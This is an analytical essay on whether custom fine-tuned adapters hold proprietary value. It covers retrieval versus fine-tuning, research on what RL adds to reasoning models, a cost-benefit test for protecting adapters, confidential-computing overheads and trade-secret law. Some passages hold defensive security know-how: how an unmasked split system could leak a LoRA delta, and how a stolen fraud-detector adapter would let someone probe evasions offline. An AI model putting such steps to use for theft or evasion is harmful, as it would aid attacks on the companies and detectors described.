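When a document changes, a company that uses retrieval can easily update its system by replacing the file. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), on regulatory compliance, gives the need for such updates as a main reason to avoid fine-tuning, since new filings and amendments keep making the trained-in knowledge out of date. If a client asks a law firm to delete a file, the firm can remove it from a document store at once. To be sure of removing it from an adapter, the firm would have to retrain the adapter without it.

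Permissions are a bigger obstacle. Lawyers at one firm are not allowed to see each other's files if their clients have competing interests. A retrieval system can check what a user may read before it searches. An adapter trained on all the files makes its knowledge available to everyone who uses it, and instructing the model not to reveal information is much less reliable than never training it on that information. The firm could train one adapter per client, but a lawyer with ten clients would need ten adapters to work together, and combining adapters failed in Rakotonirina and colleagues' tests.

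Putting every document in the prompt isn't a good substitute for searching. *MegaMem* (2026) notes that models that can take in a million tokens still don't use all of them reliably, and *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* found that irrelevant text can make answers worse and more expensive. Search also has weaknesses, but models have become better at it. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, could run several searches and open documents before deciding which was relevant. It put a correct document first 49.6% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the best method that relied on a single text comparison.

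In principle, training should help most with questions that need several steps. A search for the warehouse in the earlier example might never find the passage about who owns Birch, but a model that had learned both facts could connect them. Yang and colleagues' model could compare two articles by the same writer with neither in its prompt, although no generated text had covered both. But on Raghavendra and colleagues' two-step questions about recent news, the better model still did best with the news in its prompt. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) also warns that supervised fine-tuning can raise scores by teaching the form of the answer, so a gain doesn't always mean that the model has learned the facts.

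Companies can combine fine-tuning with retrieval. Adding retrieval to the base Llama 3 8B raised its accuracy on Yang and colleagues' questions to 60.4%, and adding it to the EntiGraph version raised accuracy to 62.6%. The search almost always found the right article, so the extra 2.2 points came from the additional training, a real but small gain for 455 million tokens of text.

### When the knowledge is in the delta

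A company's training method mainly determines whether its delta contains proprietary knowledge in usable form. A few passes over manuals with a small adapter will probably teach the model the manuals' vocabulary and tone, along with scattered facts that it can't use reliably. Thomson Reuters' 200 billion tokens of legal, news and other text are much closer to the scale at which models learn a subject. A thief who took the resulting delta could plausibly get a good deal of legal knowledge with it.

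EntiGraph and Active Reading teach a model facts by restating each one many times, and repetition generally makes training data easier to extract from a model. A company that successfully teaches a model its confidential facts therefore has more reason to protect the delta than one that fails. It also has to protect the generated training text, which is a second copy of the source documents in plainer language.

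A document store is the sensible place for facts that change often, that only some users may see, or that the model must quote exactly. The delta may then hold the skill of searching the store and interpreting the results, but a thief who took only the delta would get few of the facts. The store would be more valuable to the thief, because it works with any model and people can read it without one. Encrypting the adapter doesn't protect the store, so the company has to secure the store separately. It also has to secure the prompts, because every retrieved passage goes through the machine that runs the model.

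## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or brings out existing ones

A company that keeps its facts in a document store still needs a model that can search the store well and draw the right conclusions from the results. Cursor, Fin and Harvey all used RL to train these kinds of skills. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new skills or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The answer affects how easily a rival with the same base model could do without the delta.

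### At most one bit per answer

Suppose a model writes a 5,000-token solution and a grader marks it right or wrong. If the model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the average information in the mark, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward provides one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. If the model's attempt is 5,000 tokens long, those tokens add no information about the task, because the model wrote them itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from every token of an answer that comes from outside. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text contains about one bit of information per token, so a 5,000-token example answer could supply thousands of bits.

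The one-bit limit applies to policy gradient methods such as GRPO, which use the score only to set how far to raise or lower an answer's probability. Other kinds of RL could teach the model more from each attempt, for instance by training it to predict how its environment will respond.

If RL supplies so little information, a very small adapter should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B with RL on two sets of mathematics problems, using adapters of different ranks. Even a rank-1 adapter reached the same accuracy as training all the weights. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL has added. A larger run with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave the same result, and the models trained with adapters learned to backtrack and check their work, as the fully trained model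 did. Hugging Face repeated the comparison on SmolLM3-3B, where a rank-1 adapter earned as much reward during training as full fine-tuning.

The argument also applies to much bigger runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on about 5.3 million sampled answers, which could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could have produced the same model, though it did not repeat the run to check. It now seems likely that an adapter could hold the part of an improvement like Composer 2's that came from RL, which Cursor's results had left open. The part that came from continued pretraining could need far more capacity, because each token of text supplies information.

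### A delta of 26 bytes

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tried to find out how small an adapter can get. Even at rank 1, A and B have to match the width of the matrices they modify, which sets a minimum size for LoRA. Their method, TinyLoRA, avoids this by building the update out of the base model's own weights. It breaks each weight matrix W into simple patterns, ordered by strength, and keeps the strongest two. The update is

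W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the two patterns, and each P is a tiny matrix of fixed random numbers. Training changes only the numbers v, which many matrices in the model share. The smallest well-known case used 13 such numbers for all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. Anyone who has them, the public weights and the random matrices can compute the fine-tuned model.

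Training these 13 numbers with RL on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. SFT with the same two sizes reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method has to store. SFT trains the model to reproduce every detail of an example answer, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. In RL, details unrelated to success are rewarded and penalised about equally often, so their effects cancel out. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that GRPO stored none of the secrets they had planted.

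The gain may be much smaller than 15 points. Another table in the same paper lists the untrained 7B model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained numbers at 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. In that table, 76.0% is the starting score of the smaller 3B model. Morris and colleagues took the table's starting scores from another paper, so a different test procedure may explain the discrepancy. But if 88.2% is the right starting score, training 13 numbers with SFT made the model worse.

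Harder tests left more room for improvement. The 7B model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 55.2% with full training, so the 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the full gain. Twenty-six bytes seems too little to contain new methods of solving problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that RL changed its style, perhaps by getting it to write longer solutions.

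Qwen may be an unusually easy case, since its developers may have trained it on similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. All the tests were in mathematics. Still, within the Qwen2.5 family, bigger models needed fewer trained parameters to approach their best score, which suggests that the very large open models companies now customize might need even fewer for a task they can nearly do already.

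### Giving the base model more attempts

Another way to look for new skills is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Cursor's best-of-K is the same idea. The following invented example has only two problems.

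| Model | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The RL model is four times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. But with 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the RL model will never solve B. RL has made the model more reliable on A but removed its occasional ability to solve B.

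Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images, across several model families and RL methods. The RL-trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, so it might have written similar ones itself.

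With enough attempts, a model might get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one solution that was sound throughout for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RL model's 25. Luck matters even less in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

They conclude that current RL methods don't give models new ways of reasoning. SFT on a stronger model's solutions did, since a model trained that way beat its base model at every k they tried. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering a base model recovered much more of the gain from RL than of the gain from this kind of SFT.

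For a customer, however, a right answer somewhere among 256 attempts is worth little without a cheap way to recognise it.

### Better sampling from the base model

The practical objection would be weaker if one could get good answers from the base model without a grader. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this by favouring whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability. Its method, power sampling, aims to choose answers in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability of an answer x and α = 4.

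Power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling, the usual way to make a model less random, which sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose the token "a" leads to a single answer with probability 40%, while "b" leads to either of two answers with probability 30% each. Low-temperature sampling favors "b", because its total probability is 60%. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 raises each answer's probability to the fourth power before adding, so it favors "a", since 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 is greater than 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.0162. It therefore avoids first tokens that are likely only because they lead to several less likely answers.

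Nobody can compute p(x)^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. The software compares how probable the old and new versions are, and usually keeps the more probable one. The rewrite and comparison happen ten times per block. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt.

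| Method | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5 | 53.7 |

Power sampling came close to RL in mathematics and beat it in coding, which the RL training had not covered. But low-temperature sampling, a standard setting that takes no extra compute, achieved two-thirds of the apparent gain from RL in mathematics. Any company that compares its fine-tuned model with a base model sampled without lowering the temperature will overestimate how much fine-tuning adds.

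The method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as a single answer requires. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, sped it up by a factor of up to 12.6 by rewriting only near points where the model's predictions were uncertain, and got 75.8% on MATH-500 with the same model. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy to the original method at 7 to 40 times the speed. For tasks like these, a rival could replace an RL delta with extra computation, without any training data.

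### Harder problems

Better sampling seems to stop working on harder mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and compared the result with the original on 120 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students. They then changed how the base model wrote its answers to see how much of the RL model's advantage each change could recover.

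| How the answer was produced | Correct on a single attempt, % |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, with power sampling at selected points | 9.8 |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Base model, with the RL model's token wherever the two disagreed | 18.4 |
| RL model | 19.3 |

Starting answers with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. Wang and colleagues had found a much larger improvement from that opening on MATH-500, which is easier. Power sampling recovered none of the gain. Its standard version did no better than always choosing the most probable token, and it left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition.

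The RL model's tokens made a big difference, although they made up only about 4% of the text, or some 250 tokens per answer. *Sparse but Critical*, from a team at Alibaba, had reported something similar, but Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. When they began with "Alright" and used the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7%. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule more than halved its score. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording. RL had apparently made the model better at choosing what to write at particular points, which is harder to copy than a habit or a phrase.

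By Yue and colleagues' measure, none of this was new, because after 256 attempts the base model had solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. But the base model with the RL model's tokens had solved 67.5%. This was significantly more than the RL model solved, though the gain over the base model alone could be due to chance. An RL model's own pass@k can therefore understate what the model learned in training, because RL also makes its attempts more alike. Zhang and colleagues add that this does not prove RL created solutions the base model could never find.

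### Solutions the base model did not reach

Some researchers have found such solutions, or something close to them. *ProRL* argued that a model trained with RL for long enough can solve problems that its base model fails on even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this with an artificial task in which they could check every step.

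In one experiment, researchers trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reduce long strings to a single letter, rewarding only the correct final letter. The model had to finish within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it needed shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. Its training data contained no such shortcuts.

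On the two hardest of five levels, the original model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the RL model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The improvement came late in training, with shortcuts of this kind starting to spread only after about 5,000 rounds and becoming more common than single steps after about 12,500. Anyone who had stopped training early would have concluded that RL only strengthens what a model already does.

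SFT on the model's own successful answers improved the model faster at first, but the gains levelled off. It also taught many invalid shortcuts, because it trained the model to copy every step of any answer that happened to end correctly. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, to simplify logical circuits. They first taught it single steps using invented symbols. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts, while before RL it rarely solved any within 1,024. After RL, it could also simplify one kind of expression that its training had never shown or required.

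The token limit made these problems hard, and a base model with more space might have solved some of them one step at a time. RL taught the model a faster procedure for something it already knew how to do slowly. That is still a skill, and it is valuable when customers pay for each token or wait for each answer.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this difficulty by testing whether a model could combine operations. They first taught a model functions that transform text, where one might reverse a string, for example, and another might repeat it. RL on pairs of these functions then taught the model to apply both longer chains and pairs it had never practised. The ability carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

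The result depended on the choice of training problems, though. When Yuan and colleagues used RL only on single functions, the model got better at those but still could not combine them. They argue that studies like Yue and colleagues' find no new skills because those studies test models on problems the base model already solves fairly often.

Other work supports the point about training problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately through RL usually failed on problems that needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero in most cases where a problem needed a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that the answer to one became part of the next. After RL on these pairs, a four-billion-weight model solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on the separate problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025),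 in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The models could then also handle larger sets and build expressions with structures they had not practised.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a firmer limit on what RL adds. They used SFT to train a small Qwen model in one or both of two methods for solving arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suited one type of puzzle. A model trained in both averaged about 80% on easy puzzles, because it used one or the other at random. RL on harder puzzles trained it to use the right method for each type, and it reached at least 95%. Models trained only in the forward method stalled at about 60%, and those trained only in the backward method at about 50%, because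 RL never produced the missing method.

These results can be reconciled. RL can reinforce an answer only if the model sometimes produces it, so it has to start from things the base model can do. But with enough training on problems just beyond the model's usual reach, it can combine those abilities into procedures that the base model would almost never produce. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found that RL raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were difficult but still within reach. RL can therefore add skills in the ordinary sense, since most people would say that a child who can already add and multiply single digits learns something new when taught long multiplication.

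### How far the small experiments extend

The models in this dispute are much smaller than Cursor's base model, which has about a trillion weights. Yue and colleagues' largest had 32 billion, Zhang and colleagues' had eight billion, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' had 1.5 billion. Nearly all the tasks were short puzzles with a single correct answer, while Cursor's model works in many steps, reading files and running programs.

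A larger model could change the result in either direction. It probably has more abilities for RL to bring out, so the necessary delta would be smaller. But companies train such models for longer, on problems that require many skills together, and the small experiments found new skills under those conditions. Composer 2's best-of-K score rose throughout its RL, unlike the pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' run. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and tasks where the model interacts with an environment might overcome the limits they found.

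### The cost of finding a small update

Even if RL only brings out existing skills, finding the right update may take a rival a lot of work. To train the 13 numbers (26 bytes) on GSM8K, Morris and colleagues had the model write four answers to each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, for a total of 90,000 graded answers. They repeated the training with seven learning rates and three random seeds. Those 13 numbers would still hardly be worth stealing, because the school mathematics problems and their answers are public and anyone could repeat the training at low cost.

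RL yields much less information per token on longer tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that when a model writes more than 10,000 tokens before learning whether it succeeded, RL yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, it may yield less than one bit per million. Late in pretraining, a model can gain about three bits from every token. If a coding agent needed 320,000 bits, as many as the small mathematics run could supply, it would have to generate at least 320 billion tokens at one bit per million, compared with the 200 billion Thomson Reuters used for its continued pretraining.

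These limits are rough, and a developer can exceed them by giving partial credit. A legal task with a list of 30 requirements could yield more than one bit if the grader scored each requirement separately. But a rival who wanted to repeat Harvey's training would need lawyers to write the list.

The tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the base model, which learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always solves, however much computing power the developer uses. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on whole multi-step tasks whose results a grader can check, and not only on the separate skills, which are easier to supervise. Owners of real workflows already have a supply of such tasks, while outsiders would have to invent them.

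A rival might avoid these costs by copying the product's answers. If customers can see the model's full reasoning, SFT on that reasoning could transfer much of the skill, as SFT on a stronger model's reasoning did in Yue and colleagues' comparison. If the company shows only final results, the rival has much less to learn from, and the delta becomes a more attractive target for theft. The delta would also be easy to transfer. A rank-1 adapter with three million parameters takes up about six megabytes, so a limit on outgoing data that would slow the theft of a trillion weights would barely delay the theft of the adapter.

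## Which kinds of customization make a secret adapter worth protecting

An adapter needs little protection, however easy it is to copy, if nobody would gain from having it and nobody would be harmed by a leak. That depends on what the delta adds to the public base model, what an outsider would pay to recreate it, how long the improvement will last, and what the file would disclose.

### A test in four steps

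The owner should first compare the customized model with the best result an outsider could get from the public base without training. The base needs a good prompt and sensible sampling settings, because a careless comparison can make an ordinary delta look valuable. The owner then has to estimate how much money the gain is worth. Fin's two-point lead could bring in millions of dollars a year, but the same lead might be worth nothing in another product.

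The next step is to estimate what it would cost a rival to build an equally good delta. The estimate should cover the data, the graders, the failed experiments and the final training run. It should also cover delay, because a rival who needs nine months to build an adapter loses nine months of earnings from it. The owner should base the estimate on the rival's cheapest method, which may be to train on the product's own answers.

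The third step is to estimate how long the gain will last. It ends when a public model catches up, or when the product changes so much that the delta no longer helps. Let G be what a thief could earn from the delta before then, and let R be the full cost of recreating it, including delay. Then

thief's saving ≤ min(R, G)

If R is $1 million and G is $3 million, a rival who couldn't steal the delta would pay to recreate it, so theft saves the rival $1 million. If R is $3 million and G is $1 million, the rival wouldn't recreate it, so theft gains the rival the $1 million the delta earns. The actual benefit is smaller in both cases, because breaking in costs money and the owner may sue.

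The owner can lose more than the thief gains. Suppose a company makes $3 million a year from a delta, and a rival with a stolen copy forces the price down by half. If the two then share the market equally and their costs are negligible, each makes $750,000. The owner has lost $2.25 million, and customers save the $1.5 million that the thief didn't gain. A thief who published the file would gain nothing and might cost the owner even more. But the owner should count only the loss that the theft causes. If the rival would have recreated the delta within a month anyway, the owner loses only one month of its lead.

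The last step is to estimate the harm from anything the file discloses, which needs a separate entry because it doesn't depend on the gain. A protective measure is worth buying if

q × (L + D) > C

where q is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a leak, L is the owner's commercial loss from a leak, D is the disclosure harm, and C is the cost of the measure.

### Seven kinds of customization

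The table applies the test to seven kinds of delta. "Special protection" means measures beyond ordinary access control, such as running the adapter only on confidential hardware or refusing to install it on customers' machines.

| What the delta mainly contains | Gain over the public base | Outsider's cost to recreate it | How long it matters | What the file could disclose | Special protection? |
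|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and output format | Often small once the base has a good prompt | Low | Until the product changes | Little, if the examples were harmless | No |
| Tool-calling conventions | Large in the owner's product, small elsewhere | Low | Until the tools change | How internal systems work | Usually no |
| Skills trained on public data | Sometimes large | Usually low | Until a public model has them | Nothing private | Usually no |
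| Dense proprietary facts | Large for anyone without the documents | High, or impossible at any price | While the facts are current and secret | The facts | Yes |
| Skills from RL on private tasks and graders | Often large | High | Probably months | Usually little | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Personal or confidential records | Possibly none | Irrelevant | Possibly decades | The records, or whose they are | Yes |
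| Fraud or abuse detection | Varies | Largely irrelevant | Until the detector changes | How to avoid detection | Yes |

A delta that mainly sets tone and format rarely needs protecting, because a competitor can copy both from the product's answers. But if a bank trained such an adapter on real letters to its customers, it would have to protect the adapter in case someone could recover details from the letters.

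Training on a company's **tool-calling conventions** teaches the model what each tool is called, what information it needs and when to use it. This probably helps explain why Composer 2 improved most on Cursor's own benchmark. A rival with different tools would get little from the delta and could describe its own tools in a prompt. The delta would be more valuable if many companies used the same tools, such as a standard system for hospital records, and prompting didn't work well. It could also be useful to attackers, since details of internal systems could help them plan a break-in.

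Li, Ma and Yan's booking adapter is an example of a **skill trained on public data**, and an outsider could recreate it cheaply. Such an adapter would be worth protecting if its recipe had been hard to find, for instance if a company had spent a year discovering which public data to use and in what order, and its product's answers gave no hint of what it had found.

An adapter containing **dense proprietary facts** needs about as much protection as the documents it came from. Its owner may get the same benefit from retrieval over those documents, but an outsider doesn't have them. Suppose a chemical company trained a model on 20 years of unpublished test results until it could use them reliably. Without the adapter, a rival would have to repeat the tests to get the same information. The adapter would need less protection if training had left only scattered fragments of the results in the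 weights, and no special protection once the results were public.

On commercial value alone, an adapter is most worth protecting when it contains **skills from RL on private tasks and graders**. To reproduce those skills, a rival needs tasks of the right difficulty and a reliable way to score the answers, and both can be expensive. For example, companies sell imitation websites where AI agents can practise. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, these often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year.

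These prices also show that a rival can buy some of what it needs. Imitations of food-delivery sites are for sale, but an insurer's record of which settlement offers ended in court probably isn't. A delta is less worth protecting if a rival could buy what it was trained on. There is also no reason to protect it if a new public base model does the job as well, or if customers can see enough of the customized model's reasoning for a rival to train on it.

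An adapter trained on **personal or confidential records** can need protection even if it is useless to competitors. Cai, An and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* that the party harmed may not be the one earning money from the model. If a hospital supplies records to an AI company and the model leaks them, the hospital faces legal and reputational consequences while the AI company collects the revenue. The AI company may therefore underestimate the value of protection. The best reason for weaker protection would be that the hospital had removed all identifying and confidential details before training.

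The limit on a thief's saving doesn't apply to fraud or abuse detectors, so even one that took an afternoon to train could be worth hiding. The likely thief is a fraudster who wants to know which messages or transactions will get through, rather than someone who wants to sell a competing detector. Without the weights, the fraudster has to test them on the live system, where each failed attempt may get an account closed. Stealing the adapter and combining it with the public base would let the fraudster test thousands of versions in private and calculate which changes would lower the suspicion score fastest.

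Secrecy would matter much less if the detector relied mainly on facts that a fraudster couldn't change, such as the age of an account. Secrecy would also add little if the live system let anyone test unlimited messages. An owner who retrains often can limit how long a stolen copy stays useful, provided the new version doesn't make the same mistakes.

Many deltas combine several of these kinds of customization. A customer-service model might learn the company's tone from SFT on real conversations and a skill from RL on their outcomes. If both are in the same adapter, the owner can't easily release one without the other, so the whole file needs as much protection as its most sensitive content.

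### What protection costs

A company that runs an adapter on its own servers can encrypt the stored file, limit who can read it and log each access. These steps add almost nothing to the cost of generating an answer, so they make sense for nearly any unpublished adapter. It is harder to decide whether to pay for confidential hardware when the company rents machines from a cloud operator it doesn't fully trust.

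Li, Ma and Yan report an overhead of about 1% for their Intel TDX service, but this includes only the time added by encrypted connections, message handling and scheduling. They compared the service with the same model running directly on the same processor, inside the same protected environment. The service took 1.0094 times as long, with a 95% interval of 1.0064 to 1.0126. This ratio excludes any slowdown from the protected environment itself and from using an ordinary processor instead of a much faster graphics processor (GPU).

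The test also used a very small model, which took about 1.4 seconds to write at most 64 tokens per request. The overhead was 2.22% for the shortest requests and 0.48% for the longest. The rented machine would have failed a strict security check because Intel's attestation listed its platform version as out of date, so Li, Ma and Yan had to change their policy to accept that status. They also exclude copying through the model's answers and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing.

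Companies with large models need figures for GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models run on the same Nvidia B200 machine with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on reduced speed by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30% to 40% with some standard set-ups. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower.

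Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from how software sends work to the GPU. With protection on, each instruction to start a calculation passes through an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds. In an artificial test, producing one token for each of eight requests took about 181 such instructions. The protected machine took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one when the software sent them one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded them all in advance and sent them as a single unit.

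Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of this kind of protection, and measured its speed but not its security. *Confidential LLM Inference*, an academic study by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), found a slowdown of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's older H100. A company should probably plan for a somewhat larger slowdown than the vendor's best figures until it has tested its own set-up.

Another option is to protect only the adapter and run the public base on an ordinary GPU. Cai and colleagues built such a system, PKUS, which keeps each data owner's adapter in its own protected region. The owner can later withdraw the adapter by destroying the region. PKUS was 8.1 to 11.9 times faster than running everything on a protected processor or dividing the work in a simple way. They tested models with about a billion weights or fewer, and these comparisons don't show how much slower PKUS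 is than an unprotected GPU.

LoRATEE, a 2025 system that Li, Ma and Yan describe, also keeps private adapters in a protected region and runs most of the base model's calculations on a GPU. Its developers used a simulation of Intel's SGX protection, so their timings can't establish how fast the system would run on real protected hardware.

Dividing the work can also reveal the adapter if the system doesn't mask the values passed between the two parts. Because a LoRA adapter's correction BAx is linear in the input x, someone who saw the exact corrections for 4,096 linearly independent inputs to a layer of width 4,096 could solve for BA, the layer's whole delta. LoRATEE masks these values to prevent this.

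Protection is harder on a device the customer owns. Ahn and colleagues report that LoREnc, which protects a private base model by moving part of its weights into the adapter, increased running time by only 0.22%. They measured this on a phone, using one block of an image model, and assumed the phone could keep the decryption keys safe.

LoREnc was only a partial defense. It reduced the base model's score for matching images to captions from 0.267 to 0.118, but retraining on 100,000 examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. *LoRO* disguises the weights differently and reports an average response time 1.49 times normal, compared with 112 times normal when the whole model runs in a protected region.

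### Two worked cases

The two companies below and all the sums are invented, except that the second case uses SemiAnalysis' price for a practice environment.

A travel company trains a style adapter on 1,000 replies written by its staff. Each reply takes 15 minutes to write at $60 an hour, so the replies cost $15,000, and training costs another $500. A rival could instead collect 1,000 of the company's answers and train on them within a few days for $1,500. The rival would earn an extra $20,000 from the style before it went out of date. The staff's replies contain no real customers' details.

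An insurer uses RL to train an adapter for settling freight claims. Recreating it would require copies of 30 internal systems at $20,000 each, or $600,000. Experts would need to write 2,000 tasks with scoring rules, at three hours per task and $100 an hour, for another $600,000. Training and failed runs would add $300,000, bringing the total to $1.5 million, and the work would take nine months. A rival with the adapter would earn $100,000 a month from it, and the competition would cost the insurer $200,000 a month. The insurer expects public models to catch up in 18 months.

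| Invented sums | Style adapter | RL adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's possible earnings from the delta (G) | $20,000 | $1.8 million |
| Rival's spending to recreate it | $1,500 | $1.5 million |
| Rival's earnings lost to delay | Almost nothing | $900,000 |
| Full cost of recreating it (R) | $1,500 | $2.4 million |
| Most that a thief could save | $1,500 | $1.8 million |
| Owner's greatest commercial loss | $5,000 | $3.6 million |
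| Cost of confidential hardware | $61,200 | $87,000 |

The last row assumes that protection costs $60,000 to set up plus 3% of the GPU bill. That bill is $40,000 for the travel company over a year and $900,000 for the insurer over 18 months. The travel company would spend 12 times as much as it could lose, so ordinary access control is enough. The insurer should buy the hardware if it lowers the probability of theft over those 18 months by more than 2.4 percentage points ($87,000 divided by $3.6 million). If protection added 8% to the GPU bill instead of 3%, the threshold would be 3.7 points.

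Delay makes theft more valuable in the insurer's case. Recreating the adapter would cost a rival $1.5 million and leave it only nine months in which to earn $900,000, so it would never choose to do so. Theft is therefore worth the full $1.8 million to the rival. An estimate that ignored the delay would have put the saving at $1.5 million.

The insurer's decision would change if its product displayed the model's full reasoning. Suppose a rival could train on that reasoning for $200,000 and have an equally good adapter a month later. Stealing the file would save the rival at most $300,000, and the insurer would lose only one month of its lead, worth $200,000. The hardware would have to lower the probability of theft by more than 43 percentage points to be worth buying. The insurer should therefore hide the reasoning before it spends money on encrypting the weights.

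An adapter's age affects whether it is worth protecting less than one might expect. After a year, with six months of the lead left, a theft would still cost the insurer $1.2 million. The insurer has already paid the set-up cost, and running the protection for the remaining six months costs only $9,000. Protection is therefore still worthwhile if it lowers the probability of theft by more than 0.75 percentage points. If a public model caught up early, the insurer could stop paying for it.

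The travel company would need to reconsider buying the hardware if its examples were real letters about customers' medical emergencies. If a leak would cause $2 million of harm, lowering its probability by about three percentage points would justify the purchase. Replacing the letters with invented ones would probably be cheaper.

### When an adapter counts as a trade secret

Keeping an adapter secret also affects whether its owner can sue someone who takes it. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). It must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

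Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets a similar test. To qualify as a trade secret, information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must also have "commercial value because it is secret", and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Both definitions cover computer files, but not every private adapter will meet them. If an outsider can easily train an equally good style adapter, it is hard to argue that the original owes its value to secrecy. Its exact weights are worth little if others work just as well, even if nobody else would arrive at the same ones. An owner who trained an adapter with RL on private tasks has a much better argument that its value depends on secrecy.

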